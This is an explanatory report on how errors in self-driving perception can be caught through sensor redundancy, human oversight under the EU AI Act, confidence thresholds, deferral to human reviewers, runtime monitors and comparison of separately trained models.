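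The multiplication matters because it reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose each subsystem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a critical miss in any hour of driving. If their misses are independent, both fail together in one hour out of 100 million. It is hard to test a car for hundreds of millions of hours, but a company can test each subsystem for tens of thousands. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* makes this comparison and says that the common alternative, merging all the sensor data into one model, would need hundreds of millions of hours of data after every software update.

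The argument depends on the assumption that the subsystems fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single condition, such as heavy snow, makes several supposedly independent components fail together. If radar and lidar also missed the object in 1% of the camera subsystem's misses, the joint failure rate would rise from one in 100 million hours to one in a million. Testing each subsystem separately for 50,000 hours would not reveal the difference, because the cameras would have about five misses in that time, too few to show a 1% overlap. Mobileye claims only that splitting the sensors "increases" independence.

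Waymo agrees that a car needs all three sensors, but gives a different reason. Its cameras read signs and traffic lights, its lidar measures shapes and distances, and its radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes a talk by Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive: "These different sensing modalities, they're not backups to each other." Mobileye objects to this arrangement, in which each sensor supplies part of the information. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argues that a car with merged sensing has to stop driving at once if part of that sensing fails, while one with two full subsystems can carry on.

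Waymo's practice blurs the distinction. According to Electrek (2026), Dolgov showed a car that caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't clear, then drove back to the depot using its other sensors. Those sensors look very much like a backup, which suggests that a car can handle a blocked sensor without keeping two complete models of the world. Dolgov also showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. The camera images were close to useless, but the lidar showed the people clearly. Another Waymo executive, Srikanth Thirumalai, made the point in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026): "The AI can only make sense of what it sees".

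### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, thinks extra sensors can make a car less safe. "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," he wrote in August 2025. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025), a hostile article, reproduces the post in full.

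The car could brake whenever either sensor detects an obstacle. The sensors' miss rates would then multiply, as Mobileye says, making misses rarer, but their false alarm rates would add. Two sensors that each raised a false alarm every 1,000 hours would together cause one about every 500 hours. Sudden, unnecessary braking is dangerous too, and engineers may respond by making the car slower to react. Uber did so with its one-second hold on braking, which reduced the protection its lidar and radar provided.

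Tesla also argues that cameras already capture what a driver needs, since people drive by sight on roads built for that. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, told a conference in January 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's 'need AI, not sensors' claim* (2026). On this view, a pedestrian the system missed is usually visible in the video, and the solution is a network that extracts more from it. Tesla's network takes in video, navigation data and the car's motion, and directly produces steering, acceleration and braking. Such a network need not produce object labels, and without them a second model or a person would have less to check.

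Musk has not always ruled out other sensors. In private messages from 2021 that Electrek published, he wrote that camera-only driving was safer than cameras plus radar because radar now added more noise than information. He also wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied with examples and got no answer. If Musk still holds that position, he objects to poor sensors, not to using two kinds of sensor.

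Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, says Musk misunderstands how software combines sensors. He says the software doesn't have to choose between sensors because it can weight each measurement by its likely error, which gives a better estimate than any single measurement. This argument works best for distance and speed. If a camera measures an object's distance as 33 metres, give or take three, and lidar measures it as 30 metres, give or take a few centimetres, the combined estimate should be very close to 30. The labels "vehicle" and "pedestrian" can't be averaged this way, although lidar can still establish that something solid is moving towards the car's lane.

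Dolgov concedes that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product, or for a car that only has to match a human driver. But he claims that for anything much safer, weak sensing "leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". So the two companies disagree about how safe a driverless car has to be, as well as how much information a camera image contains.

### Keep a person able to overrule the machine

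Every check so far is itself a machine, built by people who had to anticipate what could go wrong. A person might recognise a situation that none of them anticipated. Sterz and colleagues list this among the main hopes for human oversight, along with better ethical judgement, and they point to studies in which operators did catch errors by automated systems. They also set out four conditions for a person to be effective:

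- Causal power: the person can actually change what happens.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

The operator in the Tempe crash had causal power, through a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but little access to what the software was doing. The clearest failure was her inattention. Sterz and colleagues describe this problem using the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They argue that oversight will not be effective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering.

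The European Union has written the idea into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, the people responsible must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
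- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces;
- intervene, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it safely to a halt.

The measures must also fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. There is no time for such checks in a car travelling at 45 mph. Even the stop button needs care, because a car that halts in a freeway lane is not in a safe state. The provision on automation bias also looks weak, because people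 can know about the bias and still have it, and Sterz and colleagues report that training has had inconsistent benefits.

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. The Act's Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections, A and B, and the laws on approving motor vehicles are in Section B (Future of Life Institute, *Annex I*). For high-risk AI in Section B products, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply in full (Future of Life Institute, *Article 2*, amended text). Some of those articles change the vehicle laws. The amendment for two- and three-wheeled vehicles requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes rules on AI safety components (Springlex, 2024), and the Act makes similar changes to the laws on cars. Article 14 may therefore influence future car rules.

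The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

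The later date matters for hospitals because the Act as passed in 2024 put medical devices in Section A, where Article 14 applies. But the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a clause that lets the Commission limit several requirements, including Article 14, where a product law already gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

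### Put people where they have time

The classic argument against relying on live supervision is older than self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial plants and aircraft, where operators had gone from controlling a process to watching a computer control it. She made four points that carry over to driving:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate, and leave the operator with whatever is left, including the situations they found too hard.
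2. Even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
3. Skills fade without practice, so the operator is out of practice at the moment of taking over, when conditions are probably unusual.
4. If the computer decides faster than a person, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

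A more reliable machine makes the second and third problems worse, because the operator has less to do. Sterz and colleagues describe the related irony that companies often adopt AI because people make mistakes, then appoint people to catch the AI's mistakes. Bainbridge wanted designers to support operators better rather than remove them, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

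Waymo also argues, on engineering grounds, that a car's real weaknesses appear only when it is solely responsible for driving, which reveals "novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". A supervising driver who brakes a little early may prevent a crash, but also prevents the company from learning what the software would have done. Waymo would rather have people work on hard cases that its automated Critic finds and decide whether new software is ready for the road.

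Philip Koopman, a safety engineer whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears above, asks what evidence should make a company take its cars off the road, and whether people outside the company should have a say. His *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* discusses Waymo cars that drove past school buses while children were getting on or off. The school district in Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during active school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He suggests a points system for driverless cars, under which repeated dangerous behaviour would force a company to suspend service or keep its cars out of the situations they handle badly.

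He also doubts announcements that a problem is fixed. By his count Waymo had already made two fixes that failed, and he roughly estimates that its cars broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. If the faulty behaviour was old, he asks why Waymo had not found it or acted on it. If it was new, earlier software's safe miles did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Either answer is a problem for a company that relies on testing and review. Koopman therefore wants outside investigators, who can publish what they learn, and independent evidence. The Austin violations came to light mainly because the buses there carry enforcement cameras.

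Koopman's argument does not rule out live supervision, and he mentions safety drivers in the cars as one of the measures Waymo could have taken. His argument is compatible with Bainbridge's because people deciding whether to suspend service have hours or days to think, while a driver may have two seconds.

One reader replied to Koopman that a car that is less safe in a few rare situations can still save lives if it is much safer overall. Waymo's crash record somewhat supports this argument. The argument is stronger against a complete shutdown than against Austin's request to keep the cars off the road for a few hours on school days, which would preserve most of the benefit.

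### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much safer than a person a driverless car should be. Much of the rest comes down to four questions of fact:

| Question | Whose case depends on a "yes" | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does a classifier's confidence expose its errors? | Those who would send only doubtful images to a person | Many wrong labels well above the threshold, especially on the same kind of road user |
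| Do models and sensors fail separately? | Those who compare models, and Mobileye with its multiplied probabilities | Two models or sensors that miss the same objects more often than chance would predict |
| Do people correct errors in time? | Those who want a person able to overrule the car as it drives | Supervisors who react too late, or accept a wrong output that they could have checked |
| Do later fixes hold? | Those who would move human effort to data, testing and review | The same failure after a recall, or a new one that the fix introduced |

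Testing Musk's objection also requires measuring whether a car drives better or worse when its sensors conflict. The answers may also differ between hospitals and roads. A radiologist can reopen a scan an hour later, so human review might catch a missed tumour even if it is too slow to save a pedestrian.

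## Whether a classifier's confidence shows which labels to review

Having a person review doubtful labels works only if those labels include most of the wrong ones. A confidence threshold is the simplest kind of runtime monitor, a component that flags labels that look unreliable while the classifier is running. More elaborate monitors examine the features inside the network, or change the picture slightly and classify it again. All these monitors work without a second model or sensor, but they can use only the information that one network has extracted from the picture.

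### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, that a review costs $d$ in the same units, and that the reviewer always finds the right label. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier's label is right. Accepting the label has an expected cost of $1 - p$, and sending the image to a person costs $d$. The review is therefore cheaper when

$$1 - p > d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - d.$$

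Under Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on the problem from the 1950s, a person reviews an image when the classifier's confidence is below $1 - d$, where $d$ is the loss from one review and an error has a loss of 1. If $d = 0.02$, one error is as bad as 50 reviews, and a person should review every image with a confidence below 98%. Suppose a car's classifier labels a picture of a person pushing a bicycle "vehicle" with 99.7% confidence. Under the rule, accepting that label has an expected loss of 0.003, which is less than the 0.02 for a review, so the car accepts the label without human review.

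Chow's $p$ is the true probability that the label is right, and a softmax output is only an estimate of it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the true probabilities exactly, which nobody does in practice. According to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), they are especially hard to estimate with deep networks. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the estimate only has to be on the correct side of the threshold. With $d = 0.02$, the threshold is 98%, so mistaking a true 98.5% for 99.9% does no harm. But if networks like this one are usually wrong about pictures like the bicycle picture, the true probability is far below 98% and the softmax output is on the wrong side of the threshold.

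The simple rule also gives every error the same cost. Suppose instead that mistaking a person for a vehicle costs 100. The classifier gave "pedestrian" 0.25% and "cyclist" 0.09%, so accepting "vehicle" has an expected cost of about 0.34, which is 17 times the cost of a review. The rule would then send the picture to a person. But it would also send every image of an ordinary van for which the two classes together get more than 0.02%, and training gives little assurance that such small probabilities are meaningful. A company can always catch more errors by making the rule stricter, but the rule's usefulness depends on how many correct labels the company must also review.

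### The curve of error against coverage

To find out, researchers sort a set of test images from the most confident to the least, accept the top part and count the errors in it. Repeating this for every possible cut gives a curve of error against coverage. Gogulapati's small CIFAR-10 network gives these points on its 10,000 test images:

| Coverage | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted labels | Errors accepted with a perfect order |
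|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 0 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 0 |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 0 |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% | 0 |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 708 |

The last column follows from a bound that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses as its benchmark. A perfect order puts every wrong label last, so a network that is right 92.9% of the time could run at 92.9% coverage without error. Real networks fall short because some pictures are ambiguous to anyone, some networks are too weak for the task, and the images in use may differ from those in training. They also fall short because the order itself is wrong, and this is the only one of these problems that a better monitor can help with.

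Confidence does help a lot in finding errors. The half of the images with the lowest confidence contained 700 of the 708 errors, and a person who reviewed only the lowest tenth would have found 425 errors, or 60% of the total. But for the fleet in the earlier estimate, reviewing a tenth of all objects would require about 333 people working at any moment.

Researchers often measure the quality of the order with one number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random order gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. Confidence had a high AUROC of 0.923 for this network, but 283 errors still got through at 90% coverage.

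### Review time in a parking study

Rohe, Margreiter and Mörtl (2025), in *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence*, measured the trade-off in working time. The service they studied uses ultrasonic sensors in passing cars to find gaps along the kerb and labels each gap "parking" or "non-parking". To test the service, engineers film a drive and label the gaps themselves, which used to take about 40 times as long as the drive. The researchers used an image classifier to do most of this labelling. It labelled every video image of a gap, a program averaged the results, and an engineer reviewed the gap if the average for the winning label was below a threshold.

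The test covered six drives with 304 gaps. Its measure was the F1 score, averaged over both labels. For the "parking" label, this score combines the share of "parking" labels that are right with the share of real parking spaces that the tool finds. With no review, the average was 79.2%. When engineers reviewed every gap below 80% confidence, it rose to 90%, at a human effort of 29.3%. Reaching 100% took an effort of about 90%.

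Rohe and colleagues express those percentages of effort as shares of driving time, not of gaps labelled. At their figure of 4.67 seconds per gap, labelling all 304 gaps by hand takes 90% of the driving time, and 29.3% is enough to label about 99. Reviewing the most doubtful third of the gaps therefore raised the score about halfway from its starting point to 100%, which it reached only when people labelled every gap.

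The standard confidence threshold of 70% left 240 gaps without review, and 29 of those had wrong labels. The tool was 92% confident in one of the wrong labels. While the car waited at a traffic light, its camera had taken about 900 nearly identical images of a 30-centimetre strip that looked like parking, and the average counted each one as separate evidence. More than half of the gaps that the tool wrongly labelled "parking" involved street signs. The tool could not read signs, so a no-parking sign could do little to lower its confidence. The study is small and parking errors don't injure anyone, but the pattern should also hold in safety-critical perception. Review finds errors fastest at first, and the last errors take more work to find because they look like correct labels.

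### Calibration changes the numbers more than the order

Temperature scaling (dividing every score by $T$) catches the bicycle error only by sending more images to review. With $T = 2$, the picture's confidence falls to 92.6%, below the 98% threshold, so a person would now review it. But the scaling also lowers the confidence of correct labels. In a two-class case, a 98% threshold after scaling is the same as a threshold of about 99.96% before it, so the company could have selected the same images by raising the threshold instead.

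With only two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two images has the higher confidence. With more classes, an image that has one strong rival label can swap ranks with one that has several weak rivals, but this has little effect overall. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured an average AUROC of 0.876 across 16 combinations of network and dataset, both before and after temperature scaling. Rabanser and Papernot reach the same conclusion theoretically and recommend methods that can reorder images. They also mention earlier studies that disagree. One found that calibration made rejection worse, and another found that temperature scaling could improve it.

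Conformal prediction is a way to build sets of labels like those described earlier, and it comes with a guarantee. A company that wants the right label in the set 98% of the time could proceed as follows:

1. Take labelled images that played no part in training, and record the probability that the classifier gave to the right label of each.
2. Find the cut-off that about 98% of those probabilities exceed.
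3. For each new image, keep every label whose probability is above the cut-off.

If the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, the prediction set will contain the right label at least 98% of the time. Like calibration, this is an average over images, so the errors can still fall on one kind of road user. A proof in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) shows why. Under the usual methods, the set always includes the classifier's top label, so every correctly classified image counts as a success. Suppose a classifier is right on 9,700 of 10,000 images. To reach 98%, its sets need to contain the right label for only 100 of the other 300. The remaining 200 could all show people pushing bicycles, each with the single label "vehicle", and the guarantee would still hold.

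Statistical guarantees on the threshold have the same limit, and they require a lot of data. Gogulapati chose thresholds that would, with 95% certainty, keep the error rate among accepted labels below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, the rule based on confidence accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.1% of those accepted labels were wrong. With 250 labelled images it accepted only 70.8%, because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate of the error rate and so requires a stricter threshold. Road safety requires much lower error rates. To show with 95% certainty that fewer than one accepted label in a million is wrong, a company would need people to check about three million accepted labels and find no errors.

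### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule assumes a perfect reviewer. Learning to defer drops this assumption by training the classifier and the decision to consult a person together, with the person's own errors in the loss. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the loss for one image as

$$(1 - r)\,\mathbb{I}[h \neq y] + r\,\mathbb{I}[m \neq y],$$

where $y$ is the right label, $h$ the classifier's label and $m$ the reviewer's. $r$ is 1 if the system defers to the reviewer and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true. The system pays for whichever of the two gives the final answer. The best policy is to defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about that particular image.

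This version ignores the reviewer's time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds a penalty $d$ for every consultation, even when the reviewer is right. The system should then defer when the reviewer's chance of being right, minus $d$, exceeds the classifier's. For a perfect reviewer, this is Chow's rule again, and the threshold is 98% when $d = 0.02$. For a reviewer who is right 97% of the time, the threshold falls to 95%.

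The loss has abrupt jumps, so engineers train on a smoother substitute. They add a "defer" output to the network, beside "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Training raises the score for the right label on every image, and also raises the "defer" score on images that the reviewer labelled correctly. In use, the system sends an image to the reviewer if "defer" has the highest score. Mou and colleagues also give the network a record of the reviewer's recent successes and mistakes, because people's accuracy changes over a working day. Their version beat standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the reviewers were simulated in all three tests.

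How well the method handles confident errors depends on its training examples. If the classifier's confidence is 99.7%, the method will not defer to a reviewer who is right about 99% of such pictures. The "defer" output could learn to score higher than the classifier's label on pictures of people pushing bicycles, but only from training pictures that the reviewer labelled correctly and the classifier did not. A company that has those pictures can also train the classifier on them directly, so deferral seems most useful for images that remain hard for the network after such training.

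### Adding a distance to typical images

Confidence reflects only a small part of the information in a network's features. Shin and Kim's monitor, CANARY, tries to recover some of the rest without retraining the network:

1. It takes the features of training images that the network labelled correctly and finds the 512 directions along which they vary most. These mostly separate one class from another, which the confidence score already reflects, so CANARY removes them and keeps the rest.
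2. For a new image, it measures the distance from these leftover features to those of the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for its label.
3. It converts the distance and the confidence into percentiles, by comparing both with their usual values on correctly labelled images.
4. It combines the logarithms of the two percentiles in a weighted sum. On ordinary images, a search finds the weight that gives the best order, and the weight then stays fixed.

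Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks, each under 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths and on two collections of unusual photographs. It did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of these 385 tests, measured by the gap between its curve of error against coverage and the ideal curve. Measured by AUROC, it did so in 379 tests, and the largest loss was 0.0002. CANARY adds about 50 microseconds per image, so a car could run it.

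The gains from CANARY were also small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which means CANARY would correctly order about eight more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong label. EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was the least reliable before CANARY, went from 0.8318 to 0.8406, or about 88 more pairs. On one of the collections of unusual photographs, ViT-B/16 went from 0.684 to 0.687, and its ordering was poor with or without CANARY.

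The search gave confidence between 70% and 95% of the weight, which probably explains both results. A monitor whose score is mostly confidence will rarely do much worse or much better than confidence alone. Shin and Kim also acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error when the image is typical of the wrong class in every respect that the features record, because the image's distance is then small. The person with the bicycle might be such a case if the network responds mainly to the wheels and the road.

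Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment shows that a less careful design can make results worse. He combined confidence with entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, and got an AUROC of 0.9235. When he added the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, the AUROC fell to 0.8814. The harm was greatest among the most trusted labels, where the top 5,000 contained 34 errors with the distance signal and 8 without it.

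The distance did carry some information, since mislabelled images lay further from the class average than correct ones (0.71 against 0.56 on his scale). Gogulapati suggests, but has not tested, that the problem came from how he combined the signals. Thousands of correct images have nearly identical confidence, so a little noise from the distance can reshuffle them. He also designed his formula to predict errors accurately rather than to rank images in the best order, and fitted it on a sample with only 76 errors. His distance was cruder than CANARY's because it kept the directions that confidence already covers.

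His experiment used one network, trained once, and no shifted images, so it doesn't refute CANARY. Together the two papers suggest that confidence already provides most of the information this kind of distance does, and that the little the distance adds can easily disappear.

### Small changes to the picture

A different approach is to check whether the label stays the same after a harmless change to the image. Kalita and Singh made six changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and a little noise. They counted how often the label stayed the same, measured how much the confidence changed, and averaged the two into a consistency score.

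On clean images, the consistency score did worse than confidence alone, with an average AUROC of 0.819 against 0.876 over the same 16 combinations of network and dataset. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh explain the result with a short proof. A label flips only if the top score and a rival score together move by at least the gap between them. In the bicycle example, "vehicle" leads by six points, so a slight blur changes the label only if it moves those two scores by a total of at least six points. The classifier's output already includes this gap, so repeated classification can add information only if the scores move more for wrong labels than for right ones with the same gap. In the experiments they hardly did (an AUROC of 0.515).

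Checking the consistency of predictions worked better when something had distorted the classifier's confidence. On noisy images, checking whether the prediction stayed the same after blurring gave an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the gap between the top two scores, because blurring removes part of the noise that caused the error. Consistency also helped against attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255, separating attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC for confidence was 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack makes the classifier very confident in the wrong label.

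When Kalita and Singh trained a combined monitor on image damage other than noise and then tested it on noise, the gain almost disappeared (0.002). It remained only if the training had included other types of noise, so an engineer would have to anticipate noise. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but only 6% of attacks designed to do so still changed the label, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

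Kalita and Singh's results on retinal scans may matter more for rare road users. Networks that were right on only 62% to 65% of the scans kept the same label through more than 90% of the changes. One cause was an unbalanced training set, in which 8% of the images showed deposits called drusen. One network recognised just 12% of the scans that showed drusen, and its wrong labels on the rest were as stable as any other labels. Kalita and Singh then reproduced the effect with ordinary photographs by removing 98% of the training pictures for two of ten classes. The network's accuracy on those classes fell from 77% to 9%, but the stability of its labels on them fell only from 87% to 82%. If people pushing bicycles are similarly rare in a car's training data, the stability of a label is weak evidence that it is right.

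In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) look for contradictions by comparing the picture with visible attributes as well as class names. They use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A label of "camel" is more credible if "humps on back" also scores highly. For the bicycle picture, a high score for "legs" or "handlebars" would count against "vehicle". With one of their two networks, the method raised AUROC on ImageNet from 0.794 to 0.809, but a simpler use of the same attributes already reached 0.808. The method also gives a reviewer a reason for the alert.

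### Errors among the most confident labels

Most of these figures cover all images, including those that a simple threshold would catch, but the errors that matter here are above the threshold. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) tested several scores on high-confidence images alone, and the AUROC of every score fell as they raised the cut-off.

Some of that fall is unavoidable, because once the doubtful images are gone, the rest have similar confidence and are harder to tell apart by any related measure. But a car that acts on confident labels faces this harder task. Kalita and Singh's results show a similar difficulty. Among labels with at least 90% confidence, the share of changes that left a label the same had an AUROC of 0.508, about chance. The full consistency score reached 0.692, and the gap between the top two scores did best, at 0.773. Some signal therefore remains among confident labels,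 and in this case the gap, which takes the least computation, captured more of it than the measures that needed six extra runs of the network.

The robust radius, the smallest change to the pixels that alters the label, performed best in Yan and Weng's test. Misclassified images tend to have a smaller radius because they lie closer to the border between two classes. The training method RAT widens this difference by pushing correctly classified training images away from the border and pulling misclassified ones towards it. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.898 for an ordinary network's confidence to 0.959 for the retrained network's radius. On ImageNet, the retrained network's radius scored 0.847, below the 0.868 for the same network's confidence.

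### A test that would settle the question

These experiments leave open whether any monitor based on one model can find a useful share of confident errors on the road. A decisive test would need to meet five conditions:

- It uses road scenes, with separate results for pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles.
- It counts only labels above the threshold at which the car would act, and treats a run of frames showing the same object as one case.
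- The engineers fix the classifier, the monitor and all thresholds before they see the test images, which include weather, places and objects missing from the training data.
- Every monitor may flag the same number of objects, and each has to beat a plain confidence threshold raised until it flags that many.
- The engineers repeat the test with several separately trained networks.

Parts of this already exist. Shin and Kim fixed CANARY's weight before testing it on shifted images, and Yan and Weng looked at confident labels separately. Gogulapati proposes more training runs, better distance measures and a test on damaged images with unchanged thresholds. The main obstacle is that there are too few errors to study. Kalita and Singh had about 15 per run among labels above 90% confidence, too few to distinguish a monitor that catches a third of them from one that catches half. About 300 errors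 would be enough. At the error rate in the top half of Gogulapati's images, 8 in 5,000, collecting that many would take nearly 190,000 labelled objects, and many more to get 300 errors for each kind of road user.

A monitor that caught, say, half of the confident errors on pedestrians while flagging 1% of objects would be a strong reason to rely on one model and a reviewer. If no monitor could beat the raised threshold, the network's features probably don't contain the missing information, and that information would have to come from another model, another sensor or a person looking at the road.

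## Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model is useful as a check only if it disagrees with the first on pictures the first gets wrong. It need not be more accurate than the first, or even right about those pictures. Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about how often separately built programs fail together, and researchers have now measured this in image models.

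### Sending conflicts to a person

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tried the idea on ImageNet photographs. Their main classifier was ResNet-50, which they treated as a black box that outputs only a label. As a check, they had VGG-16, an older network trained on the same data, label the same pictures. The two networks disagreed on 11,645 (23.3%) of the 50,000 validation images, which are kept out of training. The researchers assumed that a person reviewed every disagreement and always found the right label.

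| Method | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% |
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% |
| Both networks combined into one classifier | 24.4% |
| ResNet-50, with perfect review of a random 23.3% of images | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50, with perfect review of the 23.3% in conflict | 10.7% |

Reviewing the images on which the two networks disagreed removed more than half of ResNet-50's errors, while merging the networks removed hardly any. On an easier test, which counts an error only when the correct label is not among the network's top five predictions, the error rate fell from 8.0% to 2.8%.

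The remaining 10.7% are all silent errors. The reviewer has corrected every image on which the labels differed, so any wrong label that is left must be one that both networks gave. The published error rates are enough to work out how often each of the possible outcomes for two models occurred:

| Outcome | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% |
| Only ResNet-50 right | 8.8% |
| Only VGG-16 right | 5.0% |
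| Both wrong, different labels | 9.5% |
| Both wrong, same label | 10.7% |

Fridman and colleagues were surprised that two networks with similar designs and the same training data, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, failed so differently. But the two often failed on the same images. When ResNet-50 was wrong, VGG-16 was also wrong 80% of the time, and 42% of the time it gave the same wrong label. Both were wrong on 20.2% of images, compared with the 7.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

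Assuming a perfect reviewer is also generous. If the reviewer errs on 5% of the conflicts, the final error rate rises by about 1.2 points to 11.9%. Conflicts are probably harder than average for people too, and if the reviewer errs on 20% of them, the final rate is 15.4%, which is still much better than ResNet-50 alone. Even a perfect reviewer can't bring the rate below 10.7%, because the reviewer never sees the images on which the models agree on a wrong label.

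Fridman and colleagues also didn't compare conflicts with the 23.3% of images on which ResNet-50 was least confident, which is the comparison that matters most for choosing between checks. They compared conflicts only with a random selection. They had a reason, since a company that buys a closed system may get no confidence score from it. But for a company that has the score, the experiment doesn't show that a second network is worth adding.

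### Disagreements about steering

The second half of *Arguing Machines* applied the idea to driving. The main system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, and the check was a neural network that the researchers had trained to steer from camera images. Their data covered 420 hours of driving with Autopilot on in 16 Teslas, including 6,500 disengagements, when either the driver took over or Autopilot handed back control.

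The comparison worked as follows:

1. The network received images showing how the view had changed over the previous second, and output a steering angle.
2. The program limited both steering angles to 10 degrees either way and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1.
3. It added up the differences between them over one second, or 30 video frames.
4. If the total exceeded a threshold, it counted the moment as a disagreement. A threshold of 10 worked best.

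To score the method, the researchers drew equal numbers of one-second windows from ordinary driving and from the periods around disengagements, which ran from five seconds before each disengagement to one second after. The program classified 90.4% of the windows in this balanced sample correctly. In the abstract, the researchers instead describe this result as predicting 90.4% of the disengagements that annotators had judged challenging.

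Disengagement periods are much rarer than uneventful driving. The 6,500 six-second periods total about 11 of the 420 hours. If the program misjudged 9.6% of both kinds of window, it would correctly flag nearly 10 hours and wrongly flag about 39. Four out of five alarms would be false, and the driver would see a warning for five or six minutes of every uneventful hour. The last second of each disengagement period may also have made the task easier, because the driver could already be steering by then.

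Fridman and colleagues installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it warned the driver on a screen within 200 milliseconds. They report that it seemed to work reliably in evening traffic, but they don't give counts of useful and false warnings. The test also didn't involve object labels, so it provides little evidence about whether a second classifier would have recognised a pedestrian.

### Programs written apart that failed together

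Safety engineers have long run separately written programs side by side, hoping that different teams make different mistakes. In this practice, called N-version programming, a voter compares the outputs and takes the majority. N-version machine learning applies the same idea to separately trained models, such as a two-version system that pairs ResNet-50 with VGG-16.

The best-known test of that hope dates from 1986. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, gave students at two American universities the specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, and each student got a different set so that a shared test would not filter out the same faults from every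 program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 resulting programs on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If every program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together on even one of a million inputs would have been about 1 in 5,000.

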